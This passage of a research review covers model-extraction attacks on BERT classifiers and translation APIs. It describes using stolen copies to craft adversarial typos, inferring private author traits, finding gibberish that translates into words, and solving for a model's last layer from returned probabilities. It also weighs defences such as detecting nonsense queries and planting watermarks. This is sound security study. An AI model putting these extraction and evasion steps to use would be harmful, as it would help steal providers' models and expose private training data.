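He, Lyu and colleagues (2021) showed in *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* that an attacker can also use a copy of a BERT classifier to choose which words to misspell when attacking the original. They trained the four classifiers they attacked, two that rate customer reviews (from Trustpilot and Yelp) and two that sort news items and blog posts by topic. They copied each one using Amazon reviews or news articles as queries. At Google's prices, the cheapest copy, of the blog classifier, would have cost $7.10 for 7,098 queries.

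For each test text, He and colleagues used the copy's gradients to find the words that most affected its answer, and added typos to them, such as a missing letter, two swapped letters, or "agg" for "egg". They then gave the misspelled text to the victim and counted its wrong answers. For comparison, they tried three published attacks that don't use gradients, and the table shows the best of the three in each case. As before, 1× means as many queries as the victim had training examples.

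| Victim | Copy's accuracy, 1× | Copy's accuracy, 5× | Victim fooled by typos, 1× | Victim fooled by typos, 5× | Best attack without gradients, 1× | Best attack without gradients, 5× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot | 85.3 | 85.8 | 48.6 | 47.3 | 27.5 | 27.1 |
| Yelp | 94.1 | 95.0 | 35.5 | 43.3 | 18.5 | 25.7 |
| News topics | 90.5 | 92.3 | 47.5 | 53.6 | 25.6 | 35.3 |
| Blog topics | 88.2 | 92.8 | 64.9 | 76.5 | 52.9 | 67.8 |

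These rates are much higher than those for translators, partly because any wrong label counts as a success, while a flip had to produce one particular German word. A misspelling can also remove information that a classifier needs, whichever model the attacker used to choose the word.

The comparison attacks change the text in other ways, so the gap between the columns reflects the type of edit as well as the use of gradients. A better control would have generated the same kind of typing errors using a classifier that had never seen the victim's answers, as Wallace et al. did for translation, or put errors in random words. He et al. report neither control. The results with extra queries give some evidence that a closer copy helps. On Yelp, news and blogs, five times as many queries made the copy more accurate and its attacks more successful, while on Trustpilot both barely changed.

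He and colleagues also varied the models on the news task, using base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet.

| Victim | Copy | Copy's accuracy | Victim fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | BERT-large | 91.0 | 59.3 |
| BERT-base | BERT-base | 90.5 | 47.5 |
| BERT-large | BERT-base | 89.9 | 42.7 |
| BERT-base | BERT-large | 90.7 | 37.2 |
| RoBERTa-base | BERT-base | 89.5 | 36.4 |
| XLNet-base | BERT-base | 89.3 | 34.4 |
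| XLNet-large | BERT-base | 89.7 | 32.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | BERT-base | 89.7 | 27.7 |

The copies' accuracy varies by less than two points, but the attacks' success rate varies by more than a factor of two. Almost any of these models is therefore a good starting point for copying the classifier, but attacks work much better when the copy starts from the model the victim used. He and colleagues conclude from the first row that more capable models are more vulnerable. The other rows suggest a different reading, since a BERT-base copy fooled BERT-base more often than it fooled BERT-large. In the two most successful pairs, the victim and the copy started from the same pretrained model.

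### Inferring private details through a copy

A copy might also reveal private details about the people whose texts trained the victim. *Killing One Bird with Two Stones* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2021) tested this on simulated BERT classifiers for Trustpilot reviews, blog posts and news. The private details were the author's gender and age group for reviews and blogs and, for news, whether each of five frequently mentioned people appeared in the text.

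The attack has three steps.

1. The attacker copies the classifier through queries.
2. The attacker runs a small set of texts with known private details through the copy, records the vector that the copy computes for each text, and trains a small network to predict the details from the vectors.
3. The attacker runs texts from the victim's training data through the copy and uses the small network to predict their private details.

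Chen and colleagues report the error of these predictions, which is 100 minus accuracy for gender and age and 100 minus F1 for the people in the news. A lower figure means the attacker learned more. Each copy in the table used as many queries as the victim had training examples.

| Source of the prediction | News | Blogs | Trustpilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the most common value | 49.9 | 49.6 | 38.2 |
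| BERT without fine-tuning | 69.4 | 44.0 | 49.4 |
| Copy made with news queries | 15.8 | 33.9 | 36.9 |
| Copy made with review queries | 17.9 | 34.3 | 36.0 |
| Copy made with the victim's own training texts | 22.7 | 36.4 | 36.8 |

The copies helped a great deal on news and moderately on blogs. On Trustpilot, the best copy predicted gender and age correctly 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.9% for always guessing the most common value. This gain nearly disappeared when the victim was built on XLNet-base and the copy on BERT-base, where the error rate was 38.1%.

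It's less clear that the copies learned these details from the victim's training data. If they had, the copy made with those texts would probably have revealed the most. Instead, it revealed less than the copies made with other news on two of the three tasks, and on the third, Trustpilot, the difference was negligible. Chen and colleagues suggest that the victim was less certain about unfamiliar texts and so returned more informative probabilities. Any model trained to sort news by topic may also learn to tell politicians from athletes, which would make particular people easier to recognise.

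Two tests that Chen and colleagues did not run could have separated these explanations. One would use a BERT model fine-tuned on public labels, with no access to the victim. The other would apply the attack to texts the victim had never trained on. If the predictions were just as good in either case, the attack would be guessing from the text, not exploiting a leak from the victim. Chen and colleagues also don't describe removing people's names from the news texts. If the names were left in, an attacker with the full text could simply read them.

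### Attacks that need no copy

In 2022, Merkhofer, Henderson and colleagues at the American research organisation MITRE tested how well attacks transfer between translation models that are not copies of each other. For *Practical Attacks on Machine Translation Using Paraphrase*, they used eight openly available models that translate from English: four into German, two into Czech and two into Chinese. They used a database of 2.3 million substitutions to generate up to 1,000 paraphrases of each of 1,418 news sentences. For each sentence, they chose the paraphrase that stayed closest to the original English while changing a model's translation the most.

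Their test of success was stricter than that of Wallace and colleagues. An edit that changes the meaning of the English ought to change the translation too, so a changed translation alone proves little. Merkhofer and colleagues therefore compute

S = 1 + d_target − d_source,

where d_target is the share of its quality that the translation loses and d_source is the share of its similarity to the original that the English loses. An attack succeeds if S is above 1, meaning that it damaged the translation more than the input. They also adjusted the similarity scores so that a given loss meant about the same in each language.

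For all eight models, attacks succeeded when tested on the model they were built for. When tested on the other models, they succeeded in only 2 of 56 pairings, both so narrowly that the scores round to 1.00. The number of successful pairings rose to 16 when the attacker could use correct human translations to choose the edits. Transfer looked much more common before the adjustment for language, when the counts were 9 and 31.

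The result is consistent with the live attacks of 2020. In 40 of the 56 pairings, the two models translated into different languages, so that an edit chosen to disturb a Czech translation, for example, was tried on a Chinese one. Each pairing also counts as one success or failure over the whole test set, while Wallace and colleagues counted single sentences. Counted by sentence, 35% of the transferred edits made without human translations did more damage to the translation than to the input. None of the eight models had learned from another, so poor transfer between them would be expected if imitation explained much of the copies' success.

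But the MITRE study also suggests a cheaper method of attack. Merkhofer and colleagues chose edits that disturbed seven models at once, then tried them on an eighth. The edits succeeded in 11 of 16 tests, including 7 of the 8 that used human translations and 4 of the 8 that didn't. An attacker could get seven public models for free, whereas copying Google's system took nearly 4.5 million queries. Nobody seems to have compared the two approaches on the same live service.

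An attacker can also target a live translator directly, without gradients or a substitute model. In *Translate your gibberish*, Chertkov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2023) searched for meaningless strings of seven Russian letters that DeepL, Google and Yandex would translate into real English words. About 43 billion seven-letter strings are possible, and the researchers limited themselves to 1,000 requests per service.

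GPT-2, an older language model, measured how surprising each Russian string and its English translation were. A string scored well if the Russian was very surprising and the English was ordinary. The search program sent 50 strings at a time, kept the five with the best scores, and made similar strings more likely in the next batch. It needed only the translations, not the gradients that an attacker could get from a copy.

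DeepL translated 13 of its 33 best strings as English words or phrases, including "Dachshund" and an obscenity, and mostly spelled out the rest in Latin letters. Google translated 11 of its 33 as the name of the newspaper *Kommersant*. Longer combinations produced fluent nonsense, such as DeepL's "Greetings from the Greetings Department of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs". When the researchers asked DeepL to translate some of its longer English outputs back into Russian, it returned an unrelated phrase or nothing.

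This resembles the malicious nonsense attack at a tiny fraction of the cost, but the attacker has much less control over the output. The search finds strings that the translator turns into some English word, but it doesn't produce a sentence chosen in advance or change one word in a normal sentence. Chertkov and colleagues selected their longer examples by hand and reported no success rate. Most of their Google results came from an older version of the translator that loaded only in an old test browser, so people using the current version could not fully reproduce them.

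### Disclosure and public records

Wallace and colleagues reported the vulnerabilities to Google, Bing and Systran and sent all three companies their proposed defence. They don't say when they did this or mention a reply. Their screenshots show the attacks working in April 2020, and the first version of the paper went online on 30 April. Published accounts don't show whether any of the companies changed its system in response.

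MITRE's ATLAS and the AI Vulnerability Database, two public catalogues of attacks on AI systems, later added the work. PromptRiskDB's *Attack on Machine Translation Services*, a third-party copy of the ATLAS record, labels the case an exercise and divides it into nine steps. The AI Vulnerability Database entry (AVID, 2023), published on 31 March 2023, lists the work under information leak, model theft and adversarial example. That entry mentions no response from the companies either. It attributes the dropped sentences to Google and Systran, although Wallace and colleagues measured them on Bing.

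## How closely a copy matches the original, and when it does better

Each copied translation system scored within a BLEU point of its original, but most attacks that worked on the copies failed on the live systems. Nearly equal test scores are therefore weak evidence that two models behave alike on other inputs. Krishna and colleagues' question-answering copies often disagreed with their victim, but a copier can match a victim exactly if the victim's owner trained only the last layer of a public model. In a few experiments, the copy gave more correct answers than the victim because the copier had contributed something the victim lacked.

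### Agreement on ordinary and unusual inputs

On real questions, Krishna and colleagues' SQuAD copies agreed with the victim model at 86.6 F1 (WIKI) and 78.1 F1 (RANDOM). On new nonsense queries like those they were trained on, agreement was only 59.2 and 50.5 F1. Two separately trained victim models agreed at 90.4 F1 on the real questions, so anyone who had SQuAD's training data could have built a closer match without querying the victim.

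Where a task has only two labels, the published figures also show how many of the victim's mistakes a copy repeats, because two wrong answers to the same question must be identical. On SST2, the victim was wrong on 6.9% of the sentences, the RANDOM copy was wrong on 9.9%, and the two differed on 7.2%. If b is the share on which both were wrong, then

(6.9 − b) + (9.9 − b) = 7.2,

so b is 4.8, and the copy repeated about 70% of the victim's mistakes. The same calculation gives about 75% for the WIKI copy. Not all of this comes from copying, since ambiguous or mislabelled sentences would mislead any model, and Krishna and colleagues did not report how many errors two separate SST2 victims share.

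### When a close match matters

A competitor who wants to sell a question-answering service can ignore a copy's low scores on nonsense, because customers ask real questions. Attackers do need the copy to agree with the victim model, and Jagielski and colleagues point out that the inputs on which it must agree depend on the attack. To create adversarial examples, an attacker needs agreement on slightly altered texts. To find out whether the victim was trained on a certain text, an attacker needs a copy with similar confidence values on both typical and unusual texts. Inspecting a copy's internal vectors for personal traits that the victim model learned unintentionally has the strictest requirement, and may need a copy that gives the same output on every possible input.

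Testing on samples cannot prove that a copy matches the original on every input. Jagielski and colleagues construct small networks that return zero on all but 1 in pᵏ inputs, where p is the number of values each input feature can take and k grows with the width of the network. For image pixels with 256 values and k = 4, that is one input in about 4.3 billion. A copier who never sends one of those inputs will build a copy that seems perfect. Jagielski and colleagues also cite a proof that, for deep networks with random parameters, the number of examples that common training methods need grows exponentially with depth. These are worst cases, and a copier of a fine-tuned BERT starts with most of the model.

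Student models often differ from their teachers in ordinary distillation too. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) found this in image classifiers, even when the student was large enough to match the teacher perfectly. When the student and teacher had the same design, the mismatch was associated with better results on new images. When the teacher was a group of models and much more accurate than the student, a closer match improved the student's accuracy.

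Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, studied language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Distillation improved the smallest model by 10.4% on mathematical problems, but agreement with the teacher correlated negatively with performance on all six sets of problems, clearly so on two (−0.63 and −0.37). It's unclear whether "performance" means the final score or the gain from distillation, which makes the negative values hard to interpret. Either way, the results don't support the idea that a student improves by imitating its teacher more closely.

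### Calculating the last layer

*Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which a copier can calculate the hidden part of a victim model almost exactly instead of approximating it by training. The provider has added one private layer to a public model, such as BERT, and trained only that layer. The copier can therefore download BERT and compute the embedding of any text, which here is one list of numbers for the whole text. Only the weights of the added layer remain unknown.

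Suppose that an embedding has just two numbers, y₁ and y₂, and that the labels are positive and negative. The last layer gives each label a score by multiplying y₁ and y₂ by weights and adding a constant. The API converts the scores into probabilities, p₊ and p₋, in such a way that the logarithm of their ratio equals the difference between the scores:

log(p₊ / p₋) = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + c.

Here w₁ and w₂ are the differences between the two labels' weights, and c is the difference between their constants. The copier sends three texts, and the table gives invented numbers for them.

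| Text | Embedding | Probability of "positive" | log(p₊ / p₋) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 62.2% | 0.5 |
| B | (2, 1) | 97.1% | 3.5 |
| C | (1, 1) | 81.8% | 1.5 |

This gives three equations with three unknowns:

w₁ + 2w₂ + c = 0.5
2w₁ + w₂ + c = 3.5
w₁ + w₂ + c = 1.5

Subtracting the third from the first gives w₂ = −1, and subtracting it from the second gives w₁ = 2, so the constant c must be 0.5. The copier can now compute the victim's probabilities for any text. Adding the same amount to both labels' scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the copier can't recover each label's separate weights and doesn't need them.

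If an embedding has n numbers, each label after the first has n + 1 unknowns, and each query gives one equation for each of those labels. So n + 1 queries are enough, as long as no equation follows from the others. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues prove that this condition holds with probability 1 if the embeddings are spread at random. Their attack works with any sufficiently varied texts, whereas earlier attacks of this type required the copier to choose the numbers that enter the layer, which here would mean finding a text with a specific embedding.

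BERT-base has embeddings of 768 numbers, so 769 queries should be enough to solve for the weights. But rounding errors can make the solution unstable, so the researchers usually sent about twice as many queries and chose the weights with the smallest squared error.

The method requires the API to return probabilities. A label alone reveals only whether w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + c is above or below zero, which gives an inequality instead of the equation the method solves. Hiding the probabilities would therefore block the method as published, though it made little difference to copies made by training.

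The next table compares victim models whose BERT layers stayed unchanged with those whose owners fine-tuned the layers. BERT-small is a version of BERT with four layers and 512-dimensional embeddings. All figures are percentages.

| Task and model | Victim's accuracy, BERT unchanged | Copy's agreement | Victim's accuracy, BERT fine-tuned | Copy's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, BERT-base | 75 | 100 | 91 | 83 |
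| SST2, BERT-small | 70 | 100 | 87 | 79 |
| MNLI, BERT-base | 43 | 100 | 83 | 44 |
| MNLI, BERT-small | 45 | 100 | 77 | 44 |

When the victim models used BERT unchanged, the copies agreed with them on every test input. Copying a BERT-base victim took 769 queries on SST2 and about 1,536 on MNLI. But these victims were hardly worth copying. The MNLI models were right less than half the time, and guessing would be right about a third of the time.

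### Why fine-tuning spoils the equations

When the provider also fine-tunes BERT, the copier no longer knows the exact embeddings that enter the last layer and can only approximate them with the public BERT. Suppose fine-tuning has moved the embedding of text A from (1, 2) to (1.5, 1.8). The victim's log ratio for that text is now 2 × 1.5 − 1.8 + 0.5 = 1.7. The copier still uses (1, 2) and writes w₁ + 2w₂ + c = 1.7. Because of this one wrong embedding, the copier gets w₂ = 0.2 instead of −1, so even the sign of the weight is wrong.

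Extra queries average out some errors, but in the experiments the gains became small beyond about two queries for each number in the embedding. Even with extra queries, the copy lacks the changes that fine-tuning made to the lower layers. The more strongly the owner fine-tuned BERT, the less the copy agreed with the original.

The best result against a fully fine-tuned victim was 83% on SST2, according to the table, though the paper's text gives a maximum of 82%. On MNLI the copies did little better than guessing. This is consistent with the accuracy of the victims that used an unchanged BERT, which suggests that nearly all of a good MNLI model's ability comes from fine-tuning the lower layers.

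Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues reached 83% agreement with 1,821 queries, and they compare this with the result of Krishna and colleagues, who reached about ten points more with 67,349. The comparison makes the calculation look more efficient than it was. In a later experiment in the same study, a copy made by ordinary training agreed with a fine-tuned BERT-base on 91.6% of SST2 sentences after only 1,536 WIKI queries. The two experiments used different victims and queries, but the calculation on its own seems to offer little once the provider has fine-tuned BERT.

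The choice of queries also affected which inputs the copy and the original agreed on. Copies calculated from 1,536 random strings agreed with a fine-tuned BERT-base victim on 90% of random inputs but only 63% of real SST2 sentences. On MNLI the figures were 74% and 36%. The SQuAD copies, by contrast, agreed more on real questions than on nonsense.

The researchers also combined the two methods. They first trained a copy on the victim's answers, then used the copy's own lower layers to compute embeddings and recalculated its last layer from the same answers, without new queries. With one query for every ten of the victim's training examples, the combination improved accuracy in 17 of 18 pairings of model and task, by the researchers' count, and agreement in 15. The largest gains were about three points in accuracy and four in agreement, but many were below one point. With only 1,024 or 1,536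 queries, the extra step more often made the copy worse, probably because its lower layers were still too unlike the victim's.

Researchers later applied last-layer extraction to commercial language models. According to *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), they obtained OpenAI's approval before extracting the last layers of its models and deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response.

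### A copy that works in more languages

A copy can outperform its victim only if the copier contributes something, such as a stronger pretrained model or more suitable texts, because an exact reproduction would only match the victim. Krishna and colleagues' copy used the stronger XLNet model and came close to its BERT victim but did not outperform it. Wallace and colleagues' translation copies all scored slightly below the originals.

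Keskar and colleagues attacked an English-only MNLI model built on RoBERTa-large. Their copy started from XLM-R, a related model pretrained on text in more than 100 languages, so its knowledge of other languages came from XLM-R rather than from the victim. The table compares the copy with an XLM-R model trained on real English examples. Human translators produced the non-English test questions.

| Language | XLM-R trained on real English MNLI data | XLM-R copy trained on random words | Difference |
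|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.1 | 77.0 | 12.1 |
| Spanish | 85.1 | 71.8 | 13.3 |
| Greek | 82.9 | 68.4 | 14.5 |
| Chinese | 80.2 | 67.6 | 12.6 |
| Swahili | 73.9 | 60.9 | 13.0 |
| Urdu | 73.8 | 60.3 | 13.5 |

The copy scored 12 to 15 points lower than the victim in all fifteen languages, including those not in the table. The ability to transfer the task between languages therefore seems to come from XLM-R's pretraining and to be unharmed by training on random words. The copy learned the task itself from the victim's answers, but less well than it would have from real examples. The further training on 5% of the real English data that improved the copy in English also helped in other languages, raising its score from 71.8 to 81.3 in Spanish and from 60.9 to 68.7 in Swahili.

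The researchers conclude that the copy generalises far better than its victim to other languages, but they don't report the victim's scores in those languages. The conclusion is plausible, since an English model would probably do badly on Chinese or Urdu. In English, the copy did worse than the victim, scoring 12 points lower on MNLI.

### Copies that beat commercial services

In *Student Surpasses Teacher*, Xu, He and colleagues (2021) report copies that beat commercial services at the services' own task. They imagine a company that has many texts from its own field but no labels or translations for them, so it sends the texts to one or more general-purpose services and trains a model on the answers.

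For sentiment analysis, Xu and colleagues queried Google and IBM with short film reviews and sentences from financial documents, and trained BERT on the returned probabilities. For German–English translation, they queried Google and Bing with legal texts and a translation of the Koran, and trained mBART, a pretrained multilingual model. To combine two services, they put both sets of answers into one training set, so each text appeared twice. The table gives accuracy for sentiment and BLEU for translation. The copies' scores are averages over five runs.

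| Texts | Queries per service | Google | Copy of Google | IBM or Bing | Copy of IBM or Bing | Copy of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 9,613 | 84.6 | 88.3 | 87.3 | 89.2 | 89.8 |
| Financial sentences | 1,968 | 68.4 | 83.9 | 58.7 | 85.0 | 89.8 |
| Legal texts | 2 million | 30.4 | 32.0 | 34.2 | 35.5 | 34.9 |
| Koran | 579,000 | 14.3 | 14.6 | 13.2 | 13.7 | 15.3 |

Every copy of a single service was more accurate than that service. The most striking case is IBM on financial sentences, where IBM was right 58.7% of the time and the copy trained on its answers was right 85.0% of the time. The copy must have disagreed with IBM on at least 26.3% of the sentences, so a copy this much better may be a poor guide to the original's weaknesses.

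Xu and colleagues attribute the gains to adapting the model to the new field. They support this with a theorem that the copy's error is at most the sum of the victim's error in its own field, twice the distance between the two fields, and a term for disagreement between copy and victim. The theorem limits how bad a copy can be, but it doesn't explain why a copy would beat its victim.

When a copy does better than the original, the likely reason is that training smooths out irregular mistakes. If a service misjudges one of several similar sentences, the copy tends to learn the answer the service gave for most of them. The copy still learns mistakes that the service makes consistently. IBM's low score may also be partly due to the service rating many dry financial sentences as neutral, since Xu and colleagues don't explain how they scored such answers.

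The commercial experiments can't separate the effect of the texts from that of the copier's pretrained model, but simulated victims provide a better test. Xu and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on long film reviews, and it scored 74.9% on financial sentences. A copy trained on this victim's answers to other financial sentences scored 83.6%. Both models started from BERT, so the texts must have caused much of the improvement.

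The benefit was smaller for translation. A copy with the same design as its simulated victim beat it by 0.5 BLEU on legal texts and 0.2 on the Koran. A copy of a larger Transformer scored 10.30 on the Koran against the victim's 10.33, contrary to the paper's claim that every copy did better than its victim.

Combining services helps when they make different mistakes, because one is often right where another is wrong. To test this, Xu and colleagues split the film-review data into quarters and trained a separate victim on each. These four victims scored between 84.5% and 86.6% on short reviews. A copy of all four scored 89.2%, more than a copy of one victim trained on all the data (88.6%). Combining weaker translators did not help in the same way on legal translation, where the copy of four partial victims scored 23.0 BLEU and the copy of the full one scored 23.8. Google's weaker legal translations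 probably also explain why the combined copy of the commercial services did worse than the copy of Bing alone.

All these victim models were used outside the field they were built for, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that copies do not beat their victims within it. Training on human-made data also gave better results in most cases. BERT trained on human labels scored 97.7% on financial sentences, and a Transformer trained on human translations scored 38.5 on legal texts and 19.5 on the Koran, all higher than any copy. The only exception was short film reviews, where a copy of two simulated victims scored 91.6%, compared with 91.5% for the model trained on human labels.

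The copier's advantage is cheaper training data. Xu and colleagues estimate that human translations of the two million legal sentences would cost $1.6 million, while Bing's translations, which produced the best copy for legal text, would cost $3,396.

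## Defences that detect, mark or mislead a copier

A provider has to answer its customers, and a copier needs only those answers, so any defence must act on the queries the provider accepts or the answers it returns. Krishna and colleagues tested two defences on their BERT victim models. One detects copying queries, and the other plants wrong answers that can later identify a copy. Wallace and colleagues tested a third, which alters translations so that a copier learns less from them, on a simulated translation system.

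Krishna and colleagues looked for defences that keep the API useful, that the copier won't notice and that don't require the provider to retrain its model. Of the simpler obstacles, hiding the probabilities barely affected the BERT copies, and Wallace and colleagues expect that adding noise to the probabilities or limiting the number of free requests would slow a copier but not stop it.

### Recognising nonsense queries

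Honest customers seldom send scrambled text. Krishna and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to tell real queries from nonsense, using original MNLI or SQuAD examples as the real queries and WIKI queries as the fake ones. The classifier's inputs are the vectors from the victim's last BERT layer and the raw scores behind the victim's answer. If it flags a query as fake, the API returns a random answer, so a copier can learn nothing from it.

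The table gives the classifier's accuracy in percent. It never saw RANDOM queries or shuffled real examples during training.

| Task | What the classifier reads | WIKI | RANDOM | Real text, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Vectors and scores | 99.3 | 99.1 | 87.4 |
| MNLI | Scores only | 90.7 | 91.2 | 82.3 |
| MNLI | Vectors only | 99.2 | 99.1 | 88.9 |
| SQuAD | Vectors and scores | 98.8 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
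| SQuAD | Scores only | 81.5 | 84.7 | 82.0 |
| SQuAD | Vectors only | 98.8 | 98.9 | 99.0 |

Nearly all of the classifier's accuracy comes from the vectors. The scores are less useful, probably because the victim models so often assign high confidence to nonsense. With both inputs, the classifier did worst on shuffled MNLI text. If half of the examples in that test were real, as in the WIKI test, it missed about a quarter of the shuffled ones.

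The 99% accuracy on the WIKI test was measured with equal numbers of real and fake queries, but nearly all queries to a commercial service are honest. Suppose that one query in a thousand comes from a copier, and that the classifier is right 99% of the time on both real and fake queries.

| Source | Queries | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Copier | 1,000 | 990 |
| Honest customers | 999,000 | 9,990 |

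About 91% of the flagged queries are honest, and each gets a random answer. If the honest queries came from 9,990 customers who sent 100 each, and the errors fell at random, about 6,300 of them would receive at least one random answer. The classifier would have to misclassify only one honest query in a thousand to bring the honest share of flagged queries down to half.

Krishna and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. On a balanced test, 99.3% accuracy means that the error rates for real and fake queries add up to 1.4%, so the classifier could have flagged anywhere from none to 1.4% of the real MNLI examples. Those examples came from the data set used to train the victim model, and false alarms would probably be more common on the messier text that paying customers send.

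A provider could reduce the problem by judging each customer's queries together instead of one at a time. With the error rates assumed above, 100 honest queries would produce about one flag on average and 100 copying queries about 99, so the two kinds of customer would be easy to tell apart. Wallace and colleagues mention a method for detecting runs of unusual queries, but warn that it may also flag honest customers whose texts are unusual. Judging customers also becomes harder when a copier spreads queries over many accounts.

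The more basic limit is that a copier can send ordinary sentences instead of nonsense. The English queries used to copy Google, Bing and Systran were ordinary sentences, with nothing for this classifier to detect. Krishna and colleagues accept this and recommend the method only for tasks where real queries are hard to collect, such as question answering, inference between sentences, and translation from languages with little available text. They add that a classifier trained on one kind of nonsense can't be expected to recognise every other kind.

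Detecting nonsense could still help against some attacks that follow copying. In the malicious nonsense attack described by Wallace and colleagues, a translation system turns gibberish into a fluent threat. They suggest that a language model could recognise the ungrammatical inputs.

### Letting the model decline to answer

The SQuAD victim in the main experiments had to answer every question with a stretch of the passage, even if the question was nonsense. Krishna and colleagues also trained a victim on SQuAD 2.0, a later version of the data set in which 33.4% of the questions have no answer in the passage. For 97.2% of RANDOM queries and 78.6% of WIKI queries, this model returned "no answer", which gave a copier no text to learn from.

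The resulting copies were much worse than those of the original SQuAD victim. The table gives F1 scores on real questions.

| Model | Questions without an answer | Questions with an answer | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 78.8 | 82.1 | 80.4 |
| WIKI copy | 61.1 | 67.6 | 64.3 |
| RANDOM copy | 70.9 | 26.6 | 48.8 |

The overall scores lie midway between the other two columns, so about half of the test questions must have had no answer. A program that always returned "no answer" would score about 50, slightly more than the RANDOM copy. The WIKI copy learned something, but on answerable questions it scored 14.5 points below its victim, compared with 4.5 points below on the original SQuAD.

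Unlike the separate classifier, this variant gives an honest customer who asks an unanswerable question a useful reply instead of a random one. But a copier can see every "no answer" and, as Krishna and colleagues point out, can leave most of them out of the training data. The cost then rises with the share of wasted queries. To collect as many answered WIKI queries as before, a copier would have to send about 4.7 times as many. At the prices used in the earlier SQuAD estimate, the bill would grow from $115 to around $550, which might deter a casual copier but would probably not deter a competitor.

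### Planting wrong answers

A provider that can't prevent copying may still want to prove that it happened. Krishna and colleagues tested a watermark for this purpose. The API deliberately answers a few queries wrongly and stores those queries and answers. A network trained on the API's outputs tends to memorise some of the wrong answers. If the provider later suspects that a service is a copy, it can send the service the stored queries and count how many of the wrong answers it returns.

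In the experiments, the API gave planted answers to 0.1% of queries, chosen at random. For MNLI, the researchers rearranged the victim's probabilities so that a different label had the highest probability. For SQuAD, they returned a single word that had little or no overlap with the victim's real answer. All the copies were trained on WIKI queries. An epoch is one pass through the training data. The last two columns cover only the queries chosen for planting, and their SQuAD figures count exact matches.

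| Copy | Epochs | Score on real test | Gave the planted answer | Gave the victim's real answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, no watermark | 3 | 77.8 | 2.8% | 94.4% |
| MNLI, watermark | 3 | 77.3 | 52.8% | 35.4% |
| MNLI, watermark | 10 | 76.8 | 87.2% | 7.9% |
| MNLI, labels only, no watermark | 3 | 77.1 | 1.0% | 98.0% |
| MNLI, labels only, watermark | 3 | 76.3 | 55.1% | 35.7% |
| MNLI, labels only, watermark | 10 | 75.9 | 94.6% | 3.3% |
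| SQuAD, no watermark | 3 | 86.2 | 0.0% | 94.3% |
| SQuAD, watermark | 3 | 86.3 | 5.7% | 14.9% |
| SQuAD, watermark | 10 | 84.8 | 74.7% | 1.1% |

The watermark showed strongly after ten epochs of training, but the copier decides how long to train. Training for ten epochs instead of three made every copy slightly less accurate on real questions, so a copier had no reason to do it. After three epochs, the watermark was clear on MNLI and faint on SQuAD. The SQuAD percentages are consistent with the copy reproducing five of 87 planted answers.

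A dispute would also require a slightly different comparison from the one in the table. The copies without a watermark seldom gave the planted answers because they had trained on the victim's real answers to the same queries. An innocent competitor's model would not have trained on those queries, and with only three labels it might often give the planted one by chance. The MNLI evidence would still be strong. About 390 queries had planted answers, and a model that matched a third of them by luck would reproduce about 130, give or take 10 or 20, whereas the watermarked copy reproduced more than 200.

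The watermark works only if the provider can query the copy. The provider can test a copied model that a competitor sells access to, but not one that someone keeps private to save on fees or to search for inputs that fool the original. The watermark is therefore useless against most of the attacks described earlier, in which the copy never leaves the attacker's computer. Krishna and colleagues add that a copier who expects a watermark can try to remove or hide it, and Wallace and colleagues note that further training can defeat watermarks of this kind.

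Honest customers also get a wrong answer to one in every thousand queries, because the provider can't exempt them without knowing who the copier is. He, Xu and colleagues (2021) add in *Protecting Intellectual Property of Language Generation APIs with Lexical Watermark* that the provider has to store the planted answers given to every customer and may have to test a suspect on millions of them. If the suspect charges for queries, the provider also has to pay for the test.

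In 2011 Google accused Microsoft of using browser toolbars to copy its search results into Bing, after results that Google had planted for made-up searches appeared there. Microsoft denied the accusation. Wallace and colleagues cite Google's blog post as evidence that companies copy one another's language systems. Google's test misled almost nobody because it used searches that no ordinary user would type, whereas an API provider has to plant wrong answers in its responses to whatever queries customers send.

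### Watermarks in the choice of words

A system that writes text can often say the same thing in several acceptable ways, so a watermark can be hidden in its choice between them without making any answer wrong. *Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction* (Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues, 2011), by a group based mainly at Google, proposed this for translation in the same year as the dispute with Bing. The purpose was to keep Google's own translations out of its training data, rather than to detect copying. The company collected translated pages from the web, and many of them were machine translations. Among the pages paired with English, 50.6% of the Tagalog text and 44.5% of the Hindi came from websites that used translation plug-ins.

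Their method has three steps.

1. The system produces a list of alternative translations for a sentence.
2. A secret function converts each alternative into a string of ones and zeros that looks random.
3. The system returns an alternative with many ones, unless it is much worse than the best translation.

Ordinary text should contain about as many ones as zeros, while watermarked text contains more ones. For a text with n digits, of which x are ones, the probability of getting at least that many by chance is

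P(X ≥ x) = Σ C(n, i) / 2ⁿ,

where the sum runs from i = x to n and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i digits out of n. If 60 out of 100 digits are ones, this probability is 2.8%. For 600 out of 1,000, it is less than one in a billion. The same slight preference therefore becomes much stronger evidence in a longer text.

Venugopal and colleagues computed the digits from sequences of three to five words, so changing one word leaves most of the digits intact. Digits based on single words caused too many false alarms, because a few common words make up much of any text and can skew the count by chance.

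Xuanli He and colleagues tested whether this watermark would pass from one model to another, although it was not designed to. They also tested a simpler method of their own. They list common words that have an interchangeable alternative, such as an adjective with a synonym or a word with British and American spellings. A secret function selects one option for each word, and the API always uses that option. A model trained on the API's output should learn the same choices.

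To test a suspected copy, the provider sends it queries and counts how many of the listed words appear in the secretly chosen form. Each word has two forms, and He and colleagues assume that a model that was not copied would use the chosen one about half the time. If 35 of 40 words match, the probability that such a model would give a result at least that uneven is about 1.4 in a million.

The next table compares the methods on translation. A model that was not copied should score about 0.5 in the second column, and the last column shows the change in BLEU.

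| Watermark based on | Share of marked choices | Probability by chance | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
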